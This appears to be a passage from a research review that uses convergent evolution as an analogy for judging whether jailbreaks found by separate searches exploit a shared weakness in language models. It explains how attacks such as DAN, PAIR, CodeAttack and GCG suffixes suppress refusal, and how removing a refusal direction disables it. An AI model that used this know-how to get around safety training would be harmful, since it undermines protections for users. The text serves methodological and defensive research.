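| Sensory genes among them | 22 | 22 |
| Genes that also show signs of selection in both species | 91 (6.6%) | 157 (8.1%) |

The cow shared more matching protein changes with the bat than the dolphin did, even though cows don't echolocate. Proteins that change a lot will sometimes change in the same way by chance. Across all pairs of the nine mammals in the study, the number of matching changes closely tracked the number of positions where both species had changed but to different amino acids. The bat and the dolphin fitted this trend. Only 14 genes had matching changes in the two echolocators and in no other pair, and none of the 14 had a known role in the senses.

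Thomas and Hahn also found that most of the original evidence was not convergence. Parker and colleagues had singled out the 117 genes that best supported grouping the bats with the dolphin, but only 19 of these had any matching changes in the newer data. A gene can fit that false grouping better for other reasons, including different changes at the same position. Zhengting Zou and Jianzhi Zhang separately applied the original measure to the bats and the cow, and got the same spread of scores as for the bats and the dolphin.

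Parker and colleagues tried to account for chance by comparing their results with computer simulations of evolution without selection, and with randomly chosen false trees. But simulations like these tend to produce less accidental convergence than real proteins do, which can make ordinary results look remarkable, so a real animal without the trait was a better control.

Some of the convergence turned out to be real. *WGCCRR* (2024), which describes software for this kind of search, notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed that several of the shared changes, including changes in prestin, affect hearing. Allard and Kumar suggest that prestin converged because only a few changes to the protein would let it work at the extremely high frequencies required. When more solutions are possible, species often evolve different ones. For example, birds at high altitude have evolved haemoglobin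 that binds oxygen more tightly, mostly through different changes in each species.

Marcovitz, Turakhia and colleagues (2017), in *A novel unbiased test for molecular convergent evolution*, then looked for convergence in groups of genes with the same function, considering only positions that rarely change in mammals. Echolocating bats and toothed whales shared 770 matching changes. This total was again unremarkable, since control pairs that included non-echolocators shared between 701 and 770. But the matches were concentrated in genes that affect the nerve cells carrying sound from the inner ear to the brain. Out of 4,300 functions, this one stood out the most, with 25 changes in 18 genes, and no function stood out in the control pairs.

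They worried that a group of genes might also stand out because the animals no longer needed it, so they tested this on three burrowing mammals with poor eyesight, including the naked mole-rat. Here the matching changes were concentrated in vision genes, but those genes had also accumulated many changes that did not match. Natural selection was no longer removing mutations that damaged eyes the animals hardly used, so mutations of all kinds had built up. The hearing genes of bats and whales had no such build-up.

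Later results have been more mixed. Another study that looked only at slowly changing positions found convergence in genes for fast-twitch muscle but little or none in genes for hearing, and Allard and Kumar describe the evidence for hearing genes, taken as a group, as often marginal. *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis* (2025) had more success with a design close to Felsenstein's. It paired each echolocator with a relative that does not echolocate, a bat with a fruit bat and a dolphin with a sheep, and searched for what set the echolocators apart. Prestin and several other known hearing proteins ranked among the highest.

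After more than a decade, the claim about prestin has held up because experimenters could change the protein and measure the effect, but the claim about the whole genome has not. Much of the jailbreak literature still shows only that an attack works on two models that supposedly share a weakness, like the bat and the dolphin. It doesn't test the attack on a model that supposedly lacks the weakness, which would serve as a control as the cow did.

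### Does repetition show that something had to happen?

People who call a jailbreak fundamental often mean that any competent search would find it. Biologists have argued about a similar claim since Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989). Gould thought that if the tape of life were replayed, small accidents would send evolution down a different path each time, and humans would almost certainly not reappear. Simon Conway Morris replied that evolution has arrived at the same solutions so often that much of the outcome was predictable, including something like us. *Convergent TP53 loss and evolvability in cancer* notes that other biologists take a middle view, in which the result depends on the starting point and the environment.

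Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal argued in 2015 that convergence can be a natural experiment on Gould's question, but that his critics had treated cases of very different evidential value alike. If two lineages inherit the same developmental machinery and then evolve the same organ, the repetition may only show that the machinery makes that organ easy to evolve. Gould could accept this, because the machinery might be an accident that a replay of evolution would not repeat. Repetition from very different starting points is harder for him to explain. Adrian Currie, in *Convergence as Evidence* (2013), defends using convergent cases to learn about the past, provided biologists combine them with other evidence about how the trait works.

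Richard Lenski has come closest to rerunning evolution from the same point. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and his laboratory grew them in identical conditions for more than three decades. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells. Their food contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on it, but the other eleven have not.

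Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether this was a rare stroke of luck by restarting evolution from samples frozen at different points in that population's history. Bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never evolved the ability again, even though the researchers tested trillions of cells. Later bacteria sometimes did, so an earlier mutation had evidently made the change possible, or at least much more likely.

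In 2016, however, another laboratory grew *E. coli* under conditions that strongly favoured using citrate, and the bacteria evolved the ability dozens of times, within 100 generations. The ability had looked like a historical accident under earlier conditions, but it was almost routine under these.

A count of one in twelve is also weak evidence of how likely the change was. If every population had the same chance of making it, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. A result that appeared in all twelve would be much more informative, since the chance would then be at least about 74%. But that estimate would apply only to bacteria with that ancestor, grown in those conditions. If all twelve Qwen attackers had settled on expert roles, the same limit would apply.

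The reverse mistake is to dismiss a vulnerability because only one search found it. Automated methods tend to miss the past-tense jailbreak, for example, but it worked. It may expose a gap in safety training as deep as the one behind role-play, even though few searches test for it.

### Requirements for a jailbreak claim

Someone who wants to argue from agreement between searches to a deep weakness should be able to do the following:

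1. Draw the family tree of the discoveries, and count how many times the pattern arose instead of how many prompts contain it.
2. State what the separate searches had inherited in common, and limit the conclusion to searches that share it.
3. Run the same searches on a comparison target that lacks the supposed weakness but is otherwise as similar as possible.
4. Show that the pattern works better on the target than other patterns do.
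5. Report the searches that never found the pattern.
6. Change the suspected cause and check that the pattern's success rate changes with it.

Suppose someone claims that role-play works because safety training contained too little fiction. To test this, an experimenter could train two copies of one base model to refuse harmful requests, using the same number of examples. One copy would see only plain requests, and the other would also see stories. If role-play made up 60% of the successful attacks on the first copy and 55% on the second, the missing fiction would explain very little of the agreement between searches. A fall from 60% to 10% would support the claim. This experiment would also go a long way towards meeting biologists' last requirement, because the experimenter would have changed the suspected cause deliberately.

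The comparison with other patterns guards against the problem with the burrowing mammals. Role-play and nearly any other pattern would "work" on a model like Pythia, which seldom refused anything. Several searches could therefore find that role-play succeeds against such a model without having found a weakness to role-play in particular.

Few published claims of rediscovery meet more than one or two of these requirements. That doesn't make the claims wrong. Meeting the first and fifth requirements would often take only some record-keeping.

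### Where jailbreaks differ from species

Attackers read each other's work, so a jailbreak can combine a character from one prompt, the formatting from another and an idea from a research paper. A branching tree will therefore describe its ancestry only roughly. Biologists have a milder version of this problem with bacteria, which pass genes to unrelated neighbours.

The targets also change in response to the attacks. Moths evolved ears that hear bats coming, but only over many generations of being hunted. A developer can read about a jailbreak and train the next version of the model against it within weeks. The patterns that many searches find are likely to be among the first that developers address. If later searches stop finding role-play, the reason may be that developers trained against it, not that the original agreement was an accident.

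Jailbreak researchers can rerun history much more easily than biologists can. Lenski's group needed decades of frozen samples, whereas someone training an attacker can save a copy of its weights every hour. To find out when the Qwen attackers became likely to adopt expert roles, Burzyński and colleagues could restart training ten times from each saved copy, with different random seeds. If nearly all the runs ended in expert roles even from the earliest copy, the starting model and training set-up would be enough to explain the pattern. If only the later copies led there, something the attacker learned during training must have made the difference, and the saved copies would show roughly when.

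## Checking whether the same pattern works by the same internal mechanism

Two independent searches could both find role-play prompts that work in different ways. One prompt might keep the target model from detecting that the request is harmful, while another might leave that detection intact but prevent the refusal that normally follows. Researchers with a model's weights can investigate this by measuring its internal activations as it processes a prompt, and then changing them.

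### Reading activations and changing them

For every token in a prompt, a model keeps a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, and each layer of the network updates the list. Researchers call these numbers activations. It helps to picture a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is then a particular combination of changes to the numbers. A simple way to find one is to run the model on two sets of requests and subtract:

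r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

A linear probe is a formula that predicts something about a prompt from its activations x. To predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of success = σ(w·x + b)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and researchers choose w and b to fit examples with known outcomes. A non-linear probe instead uses a small neural network, which can detect combinations that no single direction captures.

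Probes only read activations. In an intervention, the researcher edits the activations while the model runs and checks whether the reply changes. If r̂ is r rescaled to length one, two common edits are:

- adding a direction: x becomes x + αr, where α sets the strength
- removing a direction: x becomes x − (r̂·x)r̂

A researcher can also copy activations from one prompt's run into another's.

Interventions matter because a probe can predict success without detecting anything that causes it. Suppose half the prompts come from an attack that works 90% of the time, and half from one that works 10% of the time. A probe that only distinguishes the two attacks can then predict success with 90% accuracy.

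Real probes do rely on shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes on six models and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random attack above a random clean input. Guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.99 in the standard test but 0.87 when probes had to distinguish each attack from a matched input without the injection. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), probes scored 0.998 on datasets included in training and at best 0.918 on datasets left out.

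A probe can also detect a real signal that has no influence on the reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. On Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, probes scored 0.84 to 0.94. But pushing activations along a refusal direction during a strong attack restored no refusals, however large the push. This may have been the wrong edit, so the signal could still influence the reply, but a high probe score isn't enough to show that it does.

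### One refusal direction in 13 models

The best-known evidence for a common mechanism comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions by subtracting its average activations on 128 harmless instructions from those on 128 harmful ones, using the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They then kept the direction that controlled refusal best on separate examples.

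Removing this direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals of 100 new harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

The size of the effect varied. On another benchmark, removing the direction raised the attack success rate on Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. On Llama 2 7B, the rate after removal was 80% without the developer's default instructions but only 23% with them.

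Arditi and colleagues then ran 128 harmful instructions on Qwen 1.8B with no suffix, with a gibberish adversarial suffix that worked on the model, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong after the random suffix, but after the adversarial one it was about as weak as for harmless instructions. The eight attention heads (components that carry information from some tokens to others) that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they drew mostly on the suffix.

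The researchers acknowledge that that experiment covered only one suffix on one small model. They also warn that the "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger.

Follow-up work has supported the account of suffixes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that GCG attacks failed when the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the tokens just before the reply.

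The claim about a single direction has not held up as well on newer models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the best direction on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b overturned only 4% of refusals. Another direction removed 88% of them, but only by making the text incoherent. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the written reasoning and the activations each contribute to a refusal. Editing the activations worked less well when the reasoning stayed fixed.

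### Vectors that work across types of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested more directly whether different jailbreaks work by the same internal mechanism, comparing 25 types on four models. For each type they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between a model's activations on the same request with and without the jailbreak. Subtracting one type's vector from the activations made other types less successful, while subtracting a random vector did not.

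The vectors typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 1,536 dimensions, the hidden size of a small Qwen model, usually have a similarity within 0.05 of zero.

But random directions are too easy a comparison. Most jailbreaks wrap a short request in many extra instructions, which would change the activations in similar ways even if the instructions had no effect on refusal. Vectors from harmless wrappers of the same length would be a fairer control.

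Ball and colleagues also tested whether the common mechanism could be that jailbreaks make the model represent a request as less harmful. Effective jailbreaks generally did this, but the size of the reduction did not correspond to how often each type succeeded. In the later published version, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) still suggest only that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

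### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

If jailbreaks shared a mechanism, a probe trained on some of them should predict the success of others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt. On attack methods included in their training data, they predicted success with over 80% accuracy for three models and at least 70% for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

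The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks and left each out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing attack ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. Guessing would give 50%. Non-linear probes did no better overall. Averaged over the five models, all three types of probe scored between 57% and 61%.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on distinct mechanisms. The result fits this conclusion but has other possible explanations. Success rates differed greatly between attacks (on Ministral 8B, the median attack worked 26% of the time and the best over 90%), so the probes may have learned to recognise attacks rather than what makes them work. A probe could also rank a new attack's prompts correctly but still have low accuracy because its cut-off between success and failure was in the wrong place. Kirch and colleagues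 say there may be universal features that their probes could not detect.

They also used the probes to guide interventions, which they tested on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The models complied with 21% of these requests without intervention. Interventions guided by a non-linear probe raised compliance to 41% or lowered it to 5%, while those guided by a linear probe raised it to 28% or lowered it to 15%. So the non-linear probes had found something that affects compliance. But because the test included no jailbreaks, it does not show that any particular jailbreak works by changing the same features.

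*BASIS* (2026) reports a counterexample, in which probes trained on any one of six types of prompt injection detected the other five almost perfectly on Qwen3 8B. But these probes detected whether an injection was present, not whether it worked. All six attacks insert an instruction where there should be none, so a probe can detect them all even if they affect the model differently.

### Several independent directions

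Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradients, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that control refusal when added or removed, with little effect on harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found groups of such directions that could be mixed in any positive proportions and still control refusal. The largest groups had five perpendicular directions.

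Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers of the network mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. They then required that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test, although each new one was less effective than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together worked better than removing the direction found by subtracting averages.

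Wollschläger and colleagues then checked whether a prompt could suppress one of these directions. They ran GCG with an extra reward for suppressing it, and the resulting suffixes succeeded 36% of the time. This shows that a search can use the direction when rewarded for doing so, but not whether ordinary jailbreaks use it. They also optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, and they note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

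### Different routes to the same missing refusal

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because a refusal takes several steps. The model has to detect that the request is harmful, carry that information to the point where the reply begins, and open the reply with a refusal. An attack can prevent the refusal by disrupting any one of these steps.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found evidence that detecting harm and refusing are separate steps in Llama and Qwen models. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. To test the difference, the researchers added a question to harmless requests that asked whether the request could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer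 from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both directions to compare three successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B: the role-play prompt DAN, requests reworded by PAIR, and CodeAttack, which hides requests in computer code. Results were similar on Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
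|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |

The prompts from PAIR left the refusal direction active, and the model answered anyway. So even the supposed common end point, suppressed refusal, is not quite universal, at least as measured by this one direction. An expert using the analysis tool in *NeuroBreak* (2025) saw a similar split, in which some attack families shared a path and reworded requests followed a different one.

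Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned both models to make the two directions activate together on harmful requests. The average success rate of four jailbreak attacks fell by more than three quarters. This is some evidence that the models share a weakness in the link between registering harm and refusing. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could account for part of the improvement.

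A successful jailbreak by definition gets past a refusal, so the model's internal signal for refusal should be weak, and it usually is. The signal is also weak for harmless requests. Finding a weak refusal signal in two attacks is therefore little evidence that they exploit the same weakness, because it would be nearly as likely if they exploited separate ones.

The same problem affects interventions that block many attacks at once. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of questions with missing information. On Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones.

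Removing directions showed differences that adding them had not. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests but still refused 30 to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions. If subtracting a jailbreak vector mostly pushes a model towards refusing, the success of Ball and colleagues' vectors across jailbreaks is weak evidence about how each jailbreak works.

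### Inside a role-play jailbreak

The most detailed study of role-play is by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play wrappers and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic and form. Average refusal rates ranged from 41% to 99% without the wrappers, depending on the model and benchmark, and fell to about 10% or less with them.

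The researchers measured the difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the wrapper, as a fraction of the same difference without it. In three models, when role-play overcame a refusal, this fraction was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. So the models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, but the difference was much smaller when they began to answer. This agrees with the result for DAN.

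It can't be the whole explanation, because the fraction at the start of the reply was also low (0.26 to 0.30) when the model refused despite the role-play. Most of the drop therefore occurred when the wrapper was present, whether or not the jailbreak worked.

Chowdhury and colleagues also split the wrappers into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about how to answer. The scenario and the closing instructions reinforced each other. On average, adding the scenario raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points when the instructions were already present. In Llama, they replaced activations with those from runs that lacked one of these parts. For the scenario, replacing the output of three attention heads in one layer cut harmful compliance by 56 points. For the closing instructions, the largest cut was 33 points, and it came from a different type of component five layers earlier.

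So a single role-play prompt can act on a model in more than one place. Two prompts labeled "role-play" may depend on different places if one relies on its scenario and the other on its instructions. The researchers found that the signal weakened similarly with prompts based on an automated role-play method. But they had built their own wrappers from the motifs of earlier jailbreaks, so the two sets of prompts were probably not independent.

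Some of the edits also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Shifting the activations towards their average when the scenario was absent raised these refusals by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma.

### Testing for a shared mechanism

Someone who wants to know whether two independently discovered prompts work in the same way could combine the best parts of these studies.

A fair comparison puts the same harmful requests, and a harmless counterpart of each, into both jailbreaks and into a neutral wrapper of similar length. This is easy to get wrong with existing datasets. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that all the examples of one suffix attack in a public collection contained the same request, so a probe could have learned to detect that request instead of the attack. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests.

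Researchers can compare the internal effects of two attacks by measuring how strongly the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, both at the request and at the start of the reply, and by comparing prompts that worked with prompts that failed. Attacks that weaken this difference at different points probably work differently, even if activation along the refusal direction ends up equally low.

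Researchers can **intervene** by deriving an edit to the model's internals from one jailbreak and applying it to the other, using new requests. The invented figures below are refusal rates for two possible edits. Both edits are derived from human-written role-play prompts and tested on prompts from the gradient-based AutoDAN.

| Prompt | No edit | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in AutoDAN's role-play | 10% | 75% | 75% |
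| Harmless request in the same role-play | 2% | 5% | 70% |
| Harmful request reworded by PAIR | 10% | 15% | 75% |

Edit A would be good evidence that the two sets of role-play prompts share a mechanism that PAIR does not use. Edit B restores just as many refusals of harmful role-play, but it makes the model refuse nearly everything. Random edits of the same size are a useful further control. For example, in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), switching off features chosen for their role in refusal led the models to comply, while switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect.

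Researchers can develop the measurement on some attack families, then keep it unchanged and use it to predict which prompts from another family will work. The families should be separate in origin, not just in name. The collection examined in *Beyond AUROC* has three versions of one persuasion attack, each with prompts written by a different model. Training on two of these versions and testing on the third would test very little.

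The left-out family should also contain new requests, because some requests are more likely to be answered whatever the attack, and a probe could learn to recognize those. AUROC within that family is a better score than accuracy because it does not depend on a cut-off or on the family's overall success rate. Even 300 prompts from one family provide only one test of whether the measurement carries over to new families, so the test should be repeated with several families.

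Vicuna's weights are public, so anyone could run most of this test on the story prompt from the sharing site and the role-play prompts that AutoDAN generated. The prediction step would need a more resistant model, because the story prompt almost always worked on Vicuna, leaving too few failures to compare with the successes.

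## Testing unrelated models and retrained models

A role-play prompt may work on models from five companies because the models are related and inherited the same weakness. A model's ancestry consists of its base model (the pretrained network its developer started from), its training data, any teacher models whose answers it learned from, and its training recipe. The five models below are invented.

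| Model | Base model | Safety training data | Other models' answers in its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base 1 | Public collection | None |
| B | Base 1 | Company's own | None |
| C | Base 2 | Public collection | None |
| D | Base 3 | Company's own | Model A's |
| E | Base 4 | Company's own | None |

The number of separate cases depends on where the weakness comes from. If it comes from Base 1, then A, B and possibly D (through A's answers) are one case, leaving three cases if D is included. If it comes from the public safety data, A, C and D are one case instead. If it comes from web text that all five companies used, all five successes are one case. Companies seldom publish enough information to fill in such a table.

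A shared base model seems to affect whether a jailbreak carries over from one model to another. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a base model's activations predicted whether a jailbreak would also work on fine-tuned versions of that model, with accuracy of about 75% or higher for versions of Llama 2 7B chat.

### Why attacks on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5

An attack transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. In 2023, Zou and colleagues made GCG suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded.

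| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes, some also made on Guanaco | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. In research on image recognition, attacks transfer better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between models trained separately. They proposed testing this explanation by training copies of Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether attacks made on the copies worked better on the originals.

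Zou and colleagues' own results only partly support the explanation. The suffix made on both Vicuna and Guanaco worked best on GPT-3.5, but the better of the two suffixes made on Vicuna alone worked about as often on GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as on GPT-3.5. That may be because GPT-4 comes from the same company as GPT-3.5, and because attacks on PaLM 2 had eight chances to succeed on each request. The researchers also made suffixes on LLaMA models that had learned from Claude's answers, and these transferred better than the others on average across a group of targets. The average doesn't show whether they transferred better to Claude in particular, which the explanation predicts.

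Later work found much less transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. Suffixes made on the source models Zou and colleagues used produced an average rise of zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B chat and one version of Starling 7B. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They counted any fall in harmful replies as zero, which can only overstate transfer.

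Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 chat, so closely related models do not always share an attack. However, the suffixes made on the 13B model hardly worked on that model itself, with an average rise of 4 percentage points, so there was little to transfer. A suffix can also become too specialised. In one long run by Zou and colleagues, transfer improved during the first half and then declined, although the suffix did not get worse on the models it was made for.

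All of this concerns exact token strings, not patterns. Running a new search on a second model is a better test of whether a pattern works there than pasting in the old prompt.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a general rule about when jailbreaks transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. Twenty open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, answered each prompt ten times. A judge scored each of the about two million replies from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

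A jailbreak's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten replies. It succeeded on the target if at least one reply scored 0.5 or more. The AUROC for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models is the chance that a random jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random one that failed there.

They measured the similarity of two models separately, using 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded each model's activations at the end of every instruction, about four fifths of the way through its layers, and listed the 100 other instructions with the closest activations. The similarity score is

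neighbour links that both models have ÷ neighbour links that at least one model has

Suppose we list only two neighbours per model for a request for a pancake recipe. The neighbours are a bread recipe and a soup recipe in one model, and the same bread recipe and a shopping list in the other. The models share one of the three distinct neighbours, so their score is 0.33. With 100 neighbours per model, a score of 0.5 means the models share about 67 of them. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a higher score.

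The AUROC, averaged over the two directions for each pair, tended to rise with similarity. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The trend was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Averaging the directions leaves 190 pairs, from only 20 models in three families. The trend is clearer among the six models with at least 14 billion parameters, but these form only 15 pairs, four of them within a family. If models in the same family resemble each other and share jailbreaks, those pairs could produce much of the trend by themselves. Plotting only the pairs from different families would help to settle this.

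The AUROC also isn't a transfer rate. It will be high whenever the same prompts are easy or hard for both models, whatever the reason. For example, two small models that can't read encoded text will both fail to answer encoded requests, and this shared inability will look like agreement about jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues also measured activations at that depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship would probably be somewhat weaker in a new set of models.

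### Training one model on another's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues then tried to make models more similar. They trained a student model to learn from a teacher in another family, then used the student to attack the teacher. Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B. The training data contained the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and none of its answers to harmful requests. It also included 5,120 refusals written by the student, to keep the student from losing its safety training.

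The similarity between Gemma and the larger Qwen rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Similarity hardly changed when the student and teacher came from the same family, perhaps because such models already share so much of their training.

Transfer increased too. Angell and colleagues took the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average rose after the training in all three pairs, whatever cut-off they used for "strong". They also ran a version of GCG on the students before and after training, and the suffixes from the trained students worked better on the teachers.

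But the teacher and the set of prompts stayed the same in this experiment, and only the selection of prompts that counted as strong on the student changed. Training on the 5,120 refusals might have made the student resist the weaker jailbreaks, so that the prompts still counted as strong were mostly ones that work on nearly any model. The average on the teacher would then go up even if the student had learned nothing relevant from the teacher's answers. One could check this by training another copy of the student on its own harmless answers, with the same refusals added. The GCG result needs the same check.

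Angell and colleagues think that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that this flaw is more fundamental than gaps in safety training. If so, models with similar representations would have similar flaws. But shared training may have given the two models both their similar representations and their shared weakness. This explanation fits the experiment at least as well, because the researchers made the representations similar by training one model on the other's text.

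Both could be true, since training data might shape the representations that jailbreaks exploit. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off while transfer kept improving, which is slight evidence against representations being the whole explanation. Angell and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer. The student might also have learned something else, such as the teacher's way of opening a reply, which would help an attack like GCG that targets the opening.

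If the result holds up, independence is harder to establish. A developer could pass on a weakness through answers about cooking and grammar, even if the data contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Searching a training set for known jailbreaks would not reveal this, nor would checking that two models came from different companies.

### Whether models converge anyway

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even if they learned from different kinds of data, because they all model the same reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is right, unrelated models might develop the same weaknesses without inheriting them from a common source, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar body shapes.

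Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from the way researchers measured similarity. Many measures compare the overall arrangement of activations, and their scores are higher for models with longer lists of activations, even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Larger models have more layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be high by chance.

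To make the correction, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the order of one model's inputs, so that its activations for a picture of a dog might be compared with the other model's activations for a caption about a bridge. They repeated this many times, taking the highest similarity across layers each time, and counted only similarity that exceeded the scores of nearly all the shuffled versions.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. It lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So better models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but there is little evidence that the distances between inputs also match.

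This is fairly reassuring for Angell and colleagues, who used shared neighbours. The formula in the 2026 paper implies that two unrelated models, with 10,000 inputs and 100 neighbours per input, would share about 1 neighbour in 100 by chance, far fewer than the 44 in 100 that Gemma and Qwen shared before any training.

Agreement above chance is easy to reach, though, because any two systems that place recipes near other recipes would reach it. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped inputs need a more careful kind of shuffling, and instructions are grouped by topic. Shuffling recipes only with recipes, and poems only with poems, would show how much the models agree beyond the topic.

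Two models that match on harmless text may still differ in how they refuse. Even if all good models converged on the same neighbours, a developer could train one of them to refuse harmful stories and not train another to do so.

### Choosing comparison models

A transfer test also needs to try the request without the attack. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, count a jailbreak as transferable if it gets a harmful reply from both the large model and the small one. They tried prompts made for three large models on six small ones, including OPT-125M, a pretrained model without safety training that, like Pythia, may give harmful replies without a jailbreak. The definition suits their aim of spotting dangerous prompts from a small model's replies before a large model answers, but it can't show that the two models share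 a weakness.

A model without safety training is still useful as a comparison. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. The models gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, respectively, before safety training, and to 0% and 2.1% after it. Suppose wrapping a request in a story raised harmful replies from 0% to 50% in the safety-trained model. If it made no difference in the model without safety training, the story would be acting on whatever safety training had added. If it raised harmful replies in both, fiction might just make harmful text more likely. The requests should be ones that the model without safety training often fails to answer, so that its rate of harmful replies has room to rise.

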